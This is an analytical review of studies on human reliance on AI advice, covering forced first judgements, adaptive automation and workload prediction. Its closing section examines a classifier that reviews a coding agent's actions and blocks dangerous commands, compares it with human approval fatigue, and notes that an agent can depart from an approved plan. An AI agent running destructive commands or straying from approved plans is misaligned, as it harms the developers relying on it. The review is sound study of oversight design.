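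Much of the later research starts from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It found that forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the usual approach of showing a recommendation and an explanation. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. Forcing helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. The people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking may therefore gain the least.

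Less overreliance doesn't guarantee fewer wrong decisions. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects 8 of its 20 errors but wrongly overrides 4 of its correct answers. That leaves 16 wrong decisions. If having to judge each case first made the reviewer more independent, they might correct 12 errors but wrongly override 10 correct answers. Overreliance, measured as the share of AI errors the reviewer accepts, would fall from 60% to 40%, but wrong decisions would rise to 18.

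### Whether the person or the AI should answer first

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues measured overall accuracy in four studies of medical diagnosis. Fourteen radiologists read knee scans, 44 participants from a medical school read electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees diagnosed short endoscopy videos. In each study, clinicians in at least one group or on one set of cases answered before seeing the AI's advice. The knee and ECG studies also tested showing the advice with the case, before clinicians answered.

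| Accuracy | Knee scans | ECGs | X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Own answer first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |

In both studies that compared the two orders, people did better when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, by 7 points on knee scans and 16 on ECGs. Clinicians who answered first were also less accurate than the AI alone in three of the four studies, although the endoscopy result is uncertain because the paper gives that AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84% in different places. In the fourth study, on X-rays, clinicians who answered first beat both the AI and their own unaided accuracy by about 10 points.

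These comparisons have weaknesses. Each radiologist read half the knee scans in one order and half in the other, so an easier half could account for some of the gap. The ECG study assigned people to groups at random, but it measured unaided accuracy only in the group that answered first. If the other group was equally skilled and its mistakes were independent of the AI's, a member who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would have scored about 86%. The group scored 82%, which is so close to this limit that its members may have been better at reading ECGs than the first group.

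Cabitza and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain why answering first worked so differently across the studies. Let *H* be the person's unaided accuracy, *A* the AI's accuracy, and *R* the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly, counting only those in which one of the two is right. If their mistakes are independent, the accuracy of answering first is

***H* × *A* + [*H* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*) × *A*] × *R*.**

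The first term is the share of cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start. The expression in brackets is the share where only one is right, so the person has to choose correctly between them. Someone who deferred to the AI in every disagreement would match its accuracy. To do better, they have to settle disagreements correctly more often than the AI is right in them. The next table uses the formula to calculate both rates from the published accuracies.

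| Disagreements settled correctly | Knee scans | ECGs | X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By always following the AI | 56% | 67% | 49% | 58% |
| By always keeping one's own answer | 44% | 33% | 51% | 42% |
| By the clinicians | 47% | 58% | 78% | 52% |

On knee scans, the radiologists did little better than if they had ignored the AI. They mostly kept the answer they had committed to, although the AI was right more often than they were when the two disagreed. The orthopaedists used disagreements much better. They were about as accurate as their AI, and on a second look they could apparently tell whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

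The formula is a rough guide. Cabitza and colleagues estimated *R* with a different method that also counts changes in confidence, and got 0.84 for the ECG study. With that figure, the formula predicts 78% accuracy for answering first, 12 percentage points above the actual result.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that forcing a first judgement reduces overreliance. People who see the AI's answer first may well follow it more, as physicians did in the dermatology study. When the AI is right 70% or 80% of the time and clinicians are less accurate than it is, following it more will usually improve overall accuracy. Having people judge before they see the AI's answer can therefore make their decisions more independent but less accurate.

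### Letting another clinician settle disagreements

A workflow can also use the AI's answer without showing it to anyone, which prevents people from deferring to it. In an arrangement Cabitza and colleagues call displacement, a clinician gives a diagnosis and software compares it with the AI's. If the two match, the diagnosis stands. Otherwise, a second clinician reads the case without knowing either diagnosis, and the majority diagnosis is used.

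Using a second reader only when the first reader and the AI disagreed gave the highest accuracy in three of the studies, with 87% on knee scans, 89% on X-rays and 85% on endoscopy. On X-rays, its lead over answering first was only one point. It also needs fewer human judgements than answering first, which takes two per case. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 68% of knee scans, so only 32% would need a second reader, for an average of 1.32 judgements per scan.

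On ECGs, the arrangement reached only 63% accuracy, worse than the AI alone. Asking another reader adds little more than a coin toss would when readers are right 54% of the time.

The researchers simulated these results by combining diagnoses participants had already given. In a working clinic, the second reader would soon learn that they see only disputed cases, which might make them more careful or more doubtful. Two clinicians trained in the same hospital may also tend to miss the same things. The second reader can't catch an error that the first clinician and the AI both make, because they never see that case. This would happen in about 5% of knee scans if the first clinician's and the AI's mistakes were independent.

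### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The AI's accuracy did not change during any of these four studies. Supporters of forcing might expect it to be more useful when an AI breaks down, because people who keep forming their own views should notice that the advice has become worse. A randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds. According to Neely's (2026) commentary, *A human in the loop is not a control*, the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual cues.

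The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. Forcing physicians to form a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve performance. In the last block, those who had to do this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was wrong on every case in that block, so each accuracy figure is also the share of AI errors that physicians corrected. Forcing was meant to raise that share but seems to have lowered it.

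The 13-point gap may be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time if the physicians were split evenly and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. The mismatched cues may also have misled physicians before they saw any advice, giving those who relied on them for a first answer a reason to defend it. Neely lists other limits: the study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and most real failures are less abrupt.

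The study is stronger evidence that physicians miss a decline in the AI's accuracy than that forced first judgements are harmful. When the AI was right 90% of the time, physicians reviewing its answers were right about 81% of the time, so accepting every answer would have been better. When the AI was always wrong, they still got 58% of cases right. On those figures, review would reduce total errors only if the always-wrong condition applied to more than about 13% of cases.

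A physician who sees one case at a time cannot easily detect a change in an AI's reliability. An organisation can detect it more easily by checking the AI on a sample of cases with known answers. In 50 such cases, an AI that is 90% reliable would make about five errors, and one that has dropped to 60% would make about 20. Neely suggests that employers use planted errors to set a threshold at which the AI must hand cases to people.

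### Questions about an AI's plan

Recording an answer first is impractical when the AI's output is a long report or a plan with many steps, because the person would have to do most of the work themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking people questions about the AI's plan instead. In their online experiment, 214 people used AI for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task they saw a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

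The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both sets of questions, and a control group clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

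People who answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty output significantly less often than those who answered what-if questions. But none of the three forced groups differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that forcing reduced errors. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because even if every judgement was independent, comparing the assumptions group with the control group had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if it was about 16 points or more.

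An appendix to the paper makes the result harder to interpret because it exactly reverses the order in the main text, where the assumptions group was the most accurate. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the appendix puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both sets of questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if questions. The tasks with planted errors also change from the hardest to the easiest. The adjusted figures may be error rates mislabelled as accuracy. If so, the appendix would support the main text, with an error rate of 33% for the assumptions group against 52% for the control group. Even then, only one of the paper's two tests of that difference is statistically significant.

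The control group was also forced to make some judgements, because everyone had to rate how ready the AI's work was before the questions appeared and again afterwards. A fairer test of normal use would include people who could accept the work without rating it.

In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people work with the questions. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that it relied on information the AI didn't have. Others said the questions helped them understand the AI's reasoning. That understanding could make a faulty plan seem more reasonable, especially since the same AI model wrote both the plans and the possible answers.

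The questions didn't make the tasks feel much harder; workload ratings on a version of the NASA-TLX didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People found the double set of questions the most helpful, though it didn't significantly reduce overreliance. As in the 2021 experiment, people's preferences were a poor guide to which designs worked, so an employer can't choose a forcing design by asking staff which one they prefer.

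### Software that learns which advice to show

A forcing design treats every case alike, even though a first judgement may help with one case and waste time on the next. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose the kind of help for each decision. In this method, software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation.

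Their participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients with different health needs and goals. Before each decision, the software considered a "state", which included how uncertain the AI was, an estimate of the participant's skill and their need for cognition. It then chose one of four kinds of help:

- a recommendation with an explanation,
- an explanation without a recommendation,
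- a recommendation and explanation on request,
- no help.

When the goal was accuracy, the software received a reward whenever the participant made the right decision. When the goal was learning, the reward was the participant's score on later questions they answered without help. The researchers also trained a version that combined the two goals.

To collect training data, the researchers had 142 people make a series of decisions while the software chose the kind of help at random. Those records show what happened after each kind of help in each state. A method called Q-learning then estimates the value of giving help *a* in state *s* as

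**Q(*s*, *a*) = average of (*r* + the highest Q available in the next state),**

where *r* is the immediate reward. The software repeats this calculation over the records until the estimates settle, and afterwards picks the help with the highest value in each state. Suppose that when the AI was unsure, people made the right choice 60% of the time with only an explanation and 45% of the time with a full recommendation. If the next states were equally good, the software would learn to hold back the recommendation in such cases.

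The researchers call this approach offline because the software learns from old records and doesn't experiment on people while they rely on it. But the policy may fail in conditions that the records don't cover. For example, an office that replaced its AI model might need new records, because people could respond differently to the new model's advice.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 new participants, tested the resulting policies. In both, people who got help from the policy trained for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with other kinds of support, including a fixed recommendation with an explanation. According to Harvard's engineering school, in many cases they also did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Most experiments fail to find this synergy. Buçinca and colleagues cite two earlier projects that also reported it, by Noti and Chen and by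 Ma and colleagues, in which software learned only whether to show advice.

Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained for learning produced significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak training signal. When the goal is accuracy, the software gets some information from every decision, but when the goal is learning, it has to trace a score at the end back to a whole series of choices. They also suspect that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much. If so, a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because it could still only choose among those four.

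The policies differed depending on whether the goal was accuracy or learning, so an employer may have to decide which matters more. An office that optimised only for immediate accuracy might show its staff so many recommendations that they never learned to work without them, which was Bainbridge's concern about operators.

The records also showed that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for advice when it was available on request, so for them this design was close to having no advice. Reporting only the average effect could make the design look moderately effective when it may suit some people and give others almost no help.

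This is the best evidence for varying the advice, partly because the second experiment repeated the accuracy result with three times as many people. But the participants worked online on invented patients, and few employers could ask staff to take a personality test to set how much help the software gives them. Like deferral, the method also fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because nothing then triggers the software to hold back the recommendation.

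### Interrupting clinicians only for serious warnings

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a much simpler rule. Its AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. Green means that it found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red means that it found a potentially serious problem, and the clinician has to look at the warning before continuing. Clinicians therefore form their own judgement first on every patient, but have to respond to the AI only when the signal is red.

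Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Because these results come from ordinary care, they are more relevant to practice than measures of accuracy on invented patients.

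The study tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from interrupting only for serious problems. That would require a comparison group whose clinicians had to read every warning. The reviewers judged care from written records, and a tool that encourages fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the research.

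### When a first judgement is worth the time

Forcing a first judgement can help only if the person brings some useful knowledge to the case. How much they need depends on the AI. The next table, calculated with the formula above, shows the share of disagreements a person must settle correctly, after answering first, to beat the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy | Person is right 60% of the time | Person is right 80% of the time | Person is right 95% of the time |
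|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% | 32% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 84% |

A person who is right 95% of the time can outperform an AI that is right 70% of the time by always keeping their own answer. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same person must settle 84% of disagreements correctly to match the AI alone, because most of the disagreements will be the person's own mistakes. This requirement rises as the AI improves, which is Bainbridge's objection in numerical form. It also explains why forced first judgements could work for the orthopaedists and fail for people reading ECGs at 54% accuracy.

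A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still gain from answering first if they know things the AI doesn't and can recognise when those things matter. For example, a Nevada referee who heard a witness hesitate may have good reason to keep their own view of that witness, even if the AI is better at finding the relevant law.

The person also needs time to form a view. A referee who wrote a full ruling before opening the AI's draft would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save. After reading the file, they might need only a few minutes to write down the outcome and their main reason for it, and they could still see whether the draft reached a different conclusion. This wouldn't help them notice a false citation in a draft whose conclusion they agreed with, so they would need to check citations separately. In an emergency that develops within seconds, any compulsory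 pause could do more harm than the advice would.

An office could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgement on only a random sample of cases. If it also established the right answers for those cases, it could estimate how accurate its staff are without the AI and how well they resolve disagreements with it. It could then decide whether to require first judgements on more cases. Repeating this every few months would show whether the staff's unaided judgement was getting worse.

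## Does adjusting automation to workload prevent overload?

Adaptive automation gives people more help when they seem to need it, whereas forced first judgements and varied advice don't adjust to how busy a person is. There is little evidence yet that adaptive automation prevents overload. In small experiments, people performed better with adaptive help than with no help or badly timed help, and they usually found the work easier. But these experiments didn't compare adaptive help with the same help left on constantly, and only one reported how bad the worst moments were.

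### Air traffic controllers and brain activity

In the Toulouse experiment, Aricò and colleagues changed a trainee controller's radar screen whenever a score based on brain activity rose above a threshold. The score was a weighted sum of the strength, at different frequencies, of theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back. As a task gets harder, the theta waves tend to strengthen, while the alpha waves weaken. The threshold was the value that best balanced recognising hard traffic against false alarms.

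The screen hid irrelevant aircraft, marked whichever aircraft was calling by radio, and held back alerts that weren't critical. It also replaced the blinking collision warning with a shrinking box, which the designers expected controllers to notice faster.

The twelve trainees were near the end of a three-year course. Each worked through two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive help and one without it. In both, traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The help came on more often in the hard traffic, as intended. The workload score was lower with the help than without it in hard traffic, and about the same in easy traffic. With the help, trainees also operated the controls faster, for example when handing an aircraft to the next sector. Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.068).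 Each rating covered a whole scenario, which may have diluted any effect on the hard part.

These results are encouraging but statistically weak. The researchers ran seven tests at the 5% level, and the significant results had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.045, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The same workload score that triggered the help was also used to measure whether it worked. Hiding aircraft leaves controllers less to look at, which might change their alpha waves without freeing any attention. The other measure was speed at the controls, but a controller can issue instructions faster and still overlook two aircraft on converging paths. The study didn't report whether such errors occurred.

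### Clumsy automation

Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested two opposite ways of responding to a distracted driver. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h, and six times in each drive they had to change a CD when they heard a beep. They counted as distracted once an eye tracker showed that they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In the "backup" version, people steered and the automation took over when they were distracted. In the "forced" version, the automation steered and handed control back when they were distracted. Everyone also did a drive with no automated steering. The table gives medians, except in the first and last rows.

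| | No automated steering | Takes over when driver is distracted | Hands back when driver is distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the automation steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Greatest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

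Handing control back gave the smallest average distance from the lane centre, because flawless automation did most of the steering, but it also produced the largest peak errors. At some point, the centre of a typical driver's car was more than half a metre outside the 5-metre-wide lane. The peak error was significantly larger than with backup automation, but the difference from driving without automated steering didn't meet the study's strict standard for significance.

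Handing control back at such moments is an example of clumsy automation, which adds work when people are already busy and helps little when they aren't. The added work is often supervising or reprogramming the automation. Here, the driver only had to watch when the road was all that needed attention, then had to steer while holding a CD.

Carmakers use this approach to keep drivers watching the road while the car steers, with the loss of automation as a penalty for looking away. The penalty didn't deter drivers in this experiment, who seemed to look away slightly more than without automated steering.

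An office could make the same mistake. Suppose software detected that a Nevada referee was approving drafts within seconds, and withheld them so that the referee had to write the rulings. That might restore the attention of a bored referee. But if the referee was skimming because 30 appeals were waiting, it would add the most work on the busiest day. Underload and overload can both make people skim, but they need opposite responses, so detecting the skimming isn't enough to determine which response is needed.

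The experiment probably exaggerated the harm of handing control back. The steering wheel didn't turn while the automation was driving, so when control returned, the car's steering jumped to whatever angle the wheel was at. The road also had no other traffic.

The backup version's success depended on automated steering that never failed. Drivers looked away more when they had automated steering, which is safe only while it works. Because the automation held the car in the centre of the lane, leaving it on for the whole drive would have worked better than every version tested. The results give good reason to take work away from a busy person rather than hand it back, but they don't show that automation should switch on and off with workload.

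### Well-timed help or more help

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, gave 32 people four blocks of 20 general-knowledge questions, each with five possible answers. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and software recorded how often the mouse hovered or changed direction. The software estimated overload from these signals and the question's known difficulty. When the estimate passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. People who accepted could select any part of the question, and a small language model explained it.

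In the first block, people got no help and rated their mental effort, and the software used these ratings to adjust its estimates to each person. The other three blocks came in random order and differed only in how the threshold moved after each question. In the well-timed version, the threshold fell if someone wasn't offered help and answered wrongly, so that the next offer would come sooner. It rose if someone declined help and answered correctly. The mistimed version reversed every adjustment, and the random version moved the threshold arbitrarily.

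People got 41% of answers right in the first block and 62% in a later block with well-timed help. Timing may not account for the whole rise, because the explanations could help whenever they appeared and people may have improved with practice. To measure improvement without good timing, we can use the random and mistimed blocks, which also came after the first block and offered the same kind of explanations. Accuracy was 55% with random help and 51% with mistimed help. Well-timed help was therefore 7 points better than random help (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), which is a third of the 21-point rise.

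Even those 7 points may not come from timing alone, because people also accepted more help in the well-timed block. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Per block of 20 questions | Well-timed | Random | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Extra right answers compared with the first block | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
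| Extra right answers per accepted offer | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Each accepted offer of help was associated with about the same gain in the well-timed and random blocks, so people seem to have done better with well-timed help mainly because they accepted more of it. Liu and colleagues argue that people accepted more because the offers came at better moments. The acceptance rates support this, at 68% for well-timed offers, 44% for random ones and 39% for mistimed ones.

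But the mistimed version changed how much help people got as well as when they got it. With the rules reversed, someone who struggled without help became even less likely to be offered any, so the threshold could keep moving in the same direction. On average, the system missed 44% of the questions on which a person said they needed help, with a standard deviation of 50 points. A percentage can vary that much only if nearly everyone is close to 0% or 100%, so for most people the system caught either almost all of their difficulties or almost none. Comparing these two groups with the well-timed block would have given a rough idea of how adaptive help compares with constant help and with no help.

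The experiment also can't show that skin conductance was useful, because all three versions used the same sensors and only the rules for moving the threshold were tested. Those rules relied on knowing whether each answer was right, which is rarely possible when people review AI output.

People rated their effort significantly lower with well-timed help. In interviews, though, some described relying on the pop-up, and one said, "I kept waiting for it". Help that comes and goes can take up attention if people wonder when it will arrive.

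### Adaptive time pressure

Time pressure can sharpen attention or cause anxiety, so its timing may matter too. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, asked students arithmetic questions, such as whether the difference between two two-digit numbers was divisible by a third number. Software showed a progress bar on some questions, depending on how quickly the student had answered earlier ones, especially the last ten. The bar filled up second by second.

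The software learned when to show the bar by training on a simulated student built from 25,000 answers by real people. The simulation's predicted response times were off by about 30% on average. Even so, Xu and Zhang report that students who got the adaptive bar did better than students who saw it at random on half the problems. They recruited 80 people and analysed data from 79.

Random timing was a demanding comparison because it had outperformed no bar, a constant bar and a simple adaptive rule in the team's earlier work. Xu and Zhang suggest that people get used to a predictable signal and stop responding to it. If so, some of the benefit of adaptive systems could come from variety, and researchers would wrongly credit that benefit to good timing if they didn't include a random-timing group.

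The amount of time pressure may also have differed, since the adaptive software could show the bar on more or fewer than half the problems. The software was meant to speed up answers, because the students had been told to put accuracy first. A bar that makes people work faster adds to the demands on them, so this experiment provides evidence about timing but not about relief from overload.

### Seeing a spike coming

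All these systems react to something that has already happened, so they may respond too late to a short spike in workload. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) asked whether recent task events could give an earlier warning.

Forty-six people each kept three, five or seven simulated drones in the air during two one-hour sessions. Fuel drained at 5% a second, and people could refuel a drone only when less than a quarter of its fuel remained, which gave them five seconds before it crashed. They could see a drone's fuel level only by holding the mouse over it. To measure workload, the researchers had them press a pedal whenever a device on their shoulder buzzed, every three to five seconds.

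Low fuel across the fleet, frequent checks of drones that were low on fuel, and attempts to refuel too early all predicted slow responses. The fuel measure gave extra weight to the emptiest drones. The effects were large. A typical drop in the fuel measure (one standard deviation) slowed responses about as much as adding two drones to the screen. The predictions also worked for people whose data hadn't been used to build the model, so an employer might not need to measure every new operator. The buzzer would also no longer be needed once the model was built.

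Adding the same measures made predictions of missed signals worse than using only the number of drones and the time spent on the task. Missed signals may be a clearer sign of overload than slow responses. Boehm and colleagues also excluded seven people on the first day and five on the second from the prediction analysis because they had missed more than 45% of the signals in at least two of the three difficulty levels. Some of them may have ignored the buzzer, but others may have been the most overloaded people in the study.

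The measures did help to predict how many drones would crash in the next five seconds, but this is weak evidence that they reflect the operator's state of mind. A drone crashes when it runs out of fuel, so low fuel predicts a crash whatever state the operator is in.

Such simple facts may be enough to prevent a spike, however. Suppose three drones each have half a tank left, and refuelling one takes two seconds. None can be refuelled for another five seconds, and all three will crash in ten, so the operator can save only two. Software with access to the fuel levels can work this out before refuelling becomes possible and take over the third drone. A system triggered by signs of strain would probably act after the crash. Boehm and colleagues didn't connect their predictions to any automation, so nobody has tested whether this would work with real operators. It also requires demands that build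 up visibly, as fuel shortages do, because recent events give no warning of a sudden engine failure.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes something similar for people who review AI output. Its example is a submarine crew member who handles combat systems and also has to check security alerts from an AI. Body sensors would be impractical on watch, so software would estimate the person's load from data the submarine already records. Load would count as high if, for example, more than 15 vessels were nearby or the submarine had changed course or speed three times within an hour. The software would then hold back low-value alerts.

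The crew might then see fewer alerts just when a real intrusion could do the most harm, so Conklin and colleagues estimate the risk of an attack separately. When the submarine is connected to outside networks, the software would show more alerts, however busy the crew is. It would also record everything it had hidden and regularly make the crew review a sample. The researchers haven't tested the system, and they present its central claim, that such data can predict when people review badly, as a hypothesis.

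### How far the evidence goes

The four experiments that triggered help or time pressure provide little evidence on whether adaptive help works better than constant help or a fixed schedule, or whether its timing matters, as the next table shows.

| Experiment | People analysed | Compared adaptive version with | Reported worst moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aricò and colleagues | 12 | No help | No |
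| Cabrall and colleagues | 31 | No help, or handing control back | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 32 | Random or mistimed help | No |
| Xu and Zhang | 79 | Random time pressure | No |

The two experiments with random timing come closest to testing whether timing matters, but neither kept the amount of help or pressure equal. The small samples are a lesser problem, because in three of the four experiments each person tried every version, which removes differences in ability. The bigger problems are that the sessions were short and the participants were mostly students or young adults. Only the trainee controllers were doing a job they had trained for. An hour in a laboratory can't show whether people who learn over several weeks that help will arrive start taking on more work or stop preparing for busy periods.

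Ratings of workload are also easy to influence. The consent form in the driving experiment explained how all three versions worked, and people may expect a system designed to support them to feel easier. Cabrall and colleagues have the strongest evidence partly because they also measured the car's path.

The most important gap concerns help that can be wrong. The automated steering made no errors, and a screen that hides irrelevant aircraft gives the controller no new claims to check. But an AI that drafts rulings can make errors that referees must catch. If the Nevada office turned on drafting only when the queue was long, referees' workload might fall while their wrong decisions increased, and none of these experiments would have detected this.

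### A trial in a working control room

A field trial could take place in a control room where urgent requests arrive unevenly, such as one that handles railway faults. Operators would work under three arrangements: help that switches on when their load rises, help that is always on, and help that is on for the same total time as the adaptive help but at hours fixed in advance from records of past busy periods. The fixed schedule is a fairer comparison than random help because a sensible manager without sensors would use one, and it avoids deliberately mistiming help in a job where delays are dangerous.

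Each operator would spend four weeks on each arrangement, in random order, and the researchers would ignore data from the first week of each, while operators adjusted. The main measure would be the number of minutes in each shift when urgent requests waited longer than the safe limit, and it shouldn't use the signal that triggers the help. Independent experts would check a sample of decisions, including those in which the operator accepted the automation's proposal. After each four-week period, operators would also handle a simulated breakdown without help, to test whether the arrangement had left them less able to cope.

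Suppose operators average 12 overloaded minutes a shift, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes between shifts. Detecting a three-minute difference between two arrangements would take about 112 shifts on each. Twenty operators working five shifts a week would provide 300 on each in a 12-week rotation. Detecting a change in wrong decisions would take longer. If operators make a serious mistake in 5% of shifts, detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 900 shifts on each arrangement, or three rotations (36 weeks).

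The case for adaptive automation would be strong if it reduced overload in the worst minutes more than help at fixed hours or constant help did, without increasing the number of wrong decisions. If help at fixed hours worked as well, the control room wouldn't need to monitor its operators. If constant help did as well on overload and mistakes, and operators coped equally well with the breakdown, there would be no reason to switch the help off.

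## Is it safer to have people review everything or a selection?

Selective review could also prevent overload, but it is safe only if nearly all the decisions people never see are right. People asked to approve an AI agent's commands one by one stopped far fewer dangerous ones than a program that screened the commands for them. In breast screening, an AI's risk score let radiologists do much less reading, with no sign that they missed more cancers. The breast screening results are the stronger evidence because researchers could find out later which cancers everyone had missed.

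### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team plans would switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the developer. This model blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own systems. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking about each action.

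To compare the two arrangements, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The classifier judged the same commands. The table's counts of commands that the tester and the classifier both blocked or both allowed follow from the published totals.

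| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check would have been most useful for the commands the classifier missed, but the testers blocked only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

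The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison and published the result to justify a change it was making. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment matters less than on a company's live system. Some testers may have understood the command and reasonably assumed it could do no harm there.

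The study also measures only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped (*d*), not how many safe ones they blocked (*f*), so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, according to the company's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

These weaknesses would have to explain a very large gap between the testers and the classifier. Even if developers protecting their own work stopped four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only about 54% of them, far fewer than the classifier did.

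### How much of the failure is fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout.

This looks like approval fatigue, and it is the best measurement so far of that effect in people supervising AI agents. But Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly, so those who had already seen 50 may have been careless from the start. Random timing would have shown whether fatigue was the cause, and only about 100 testers in each group are needed to detect a fall from 17% to 5%.

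Fatigue also explains little of the overall failure, even if it caused the whole decline. If testers had stopped 17% of dangerous commands throughout, as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, while the classifier stopped 937. Turan's model assumed a tiring reviewer who starts out perfect and gets worse, but the testers in this study missed five out of six dangerous commands while still fresh. Breaks and shorter sessions therefore wouldn't have made them a good safeguard.

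One possible reason is that the testers had formed a habit of approving requests after seeing thousands of harmless ones in earlier work. The prompts may also have given them too little information to judge the requests.

### What developers approve and what they reject

Anthropic reports that developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use; it reported 93% in an earlier post. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that developers are careless.

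Developers' settings are better evidence that they find permission prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off, either entirely or for a kind of command. The alternative to selective review is therefore often no review.

The agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Developers reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for permission prompts. A plan describes the work in terms of what the developer wants, so they can judge it from their own knowledge of the task. It also comes at a natural pause, whereas permission prompts interrupt work under way.

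The figure suggests that people engage with a small number of meaningful requests, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors in them. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and plans may also be wrong more often than commands. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, where researchers planted errors in an AI's plans, people often accepted the faulty work. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, so a check is still needed before a destructive step.

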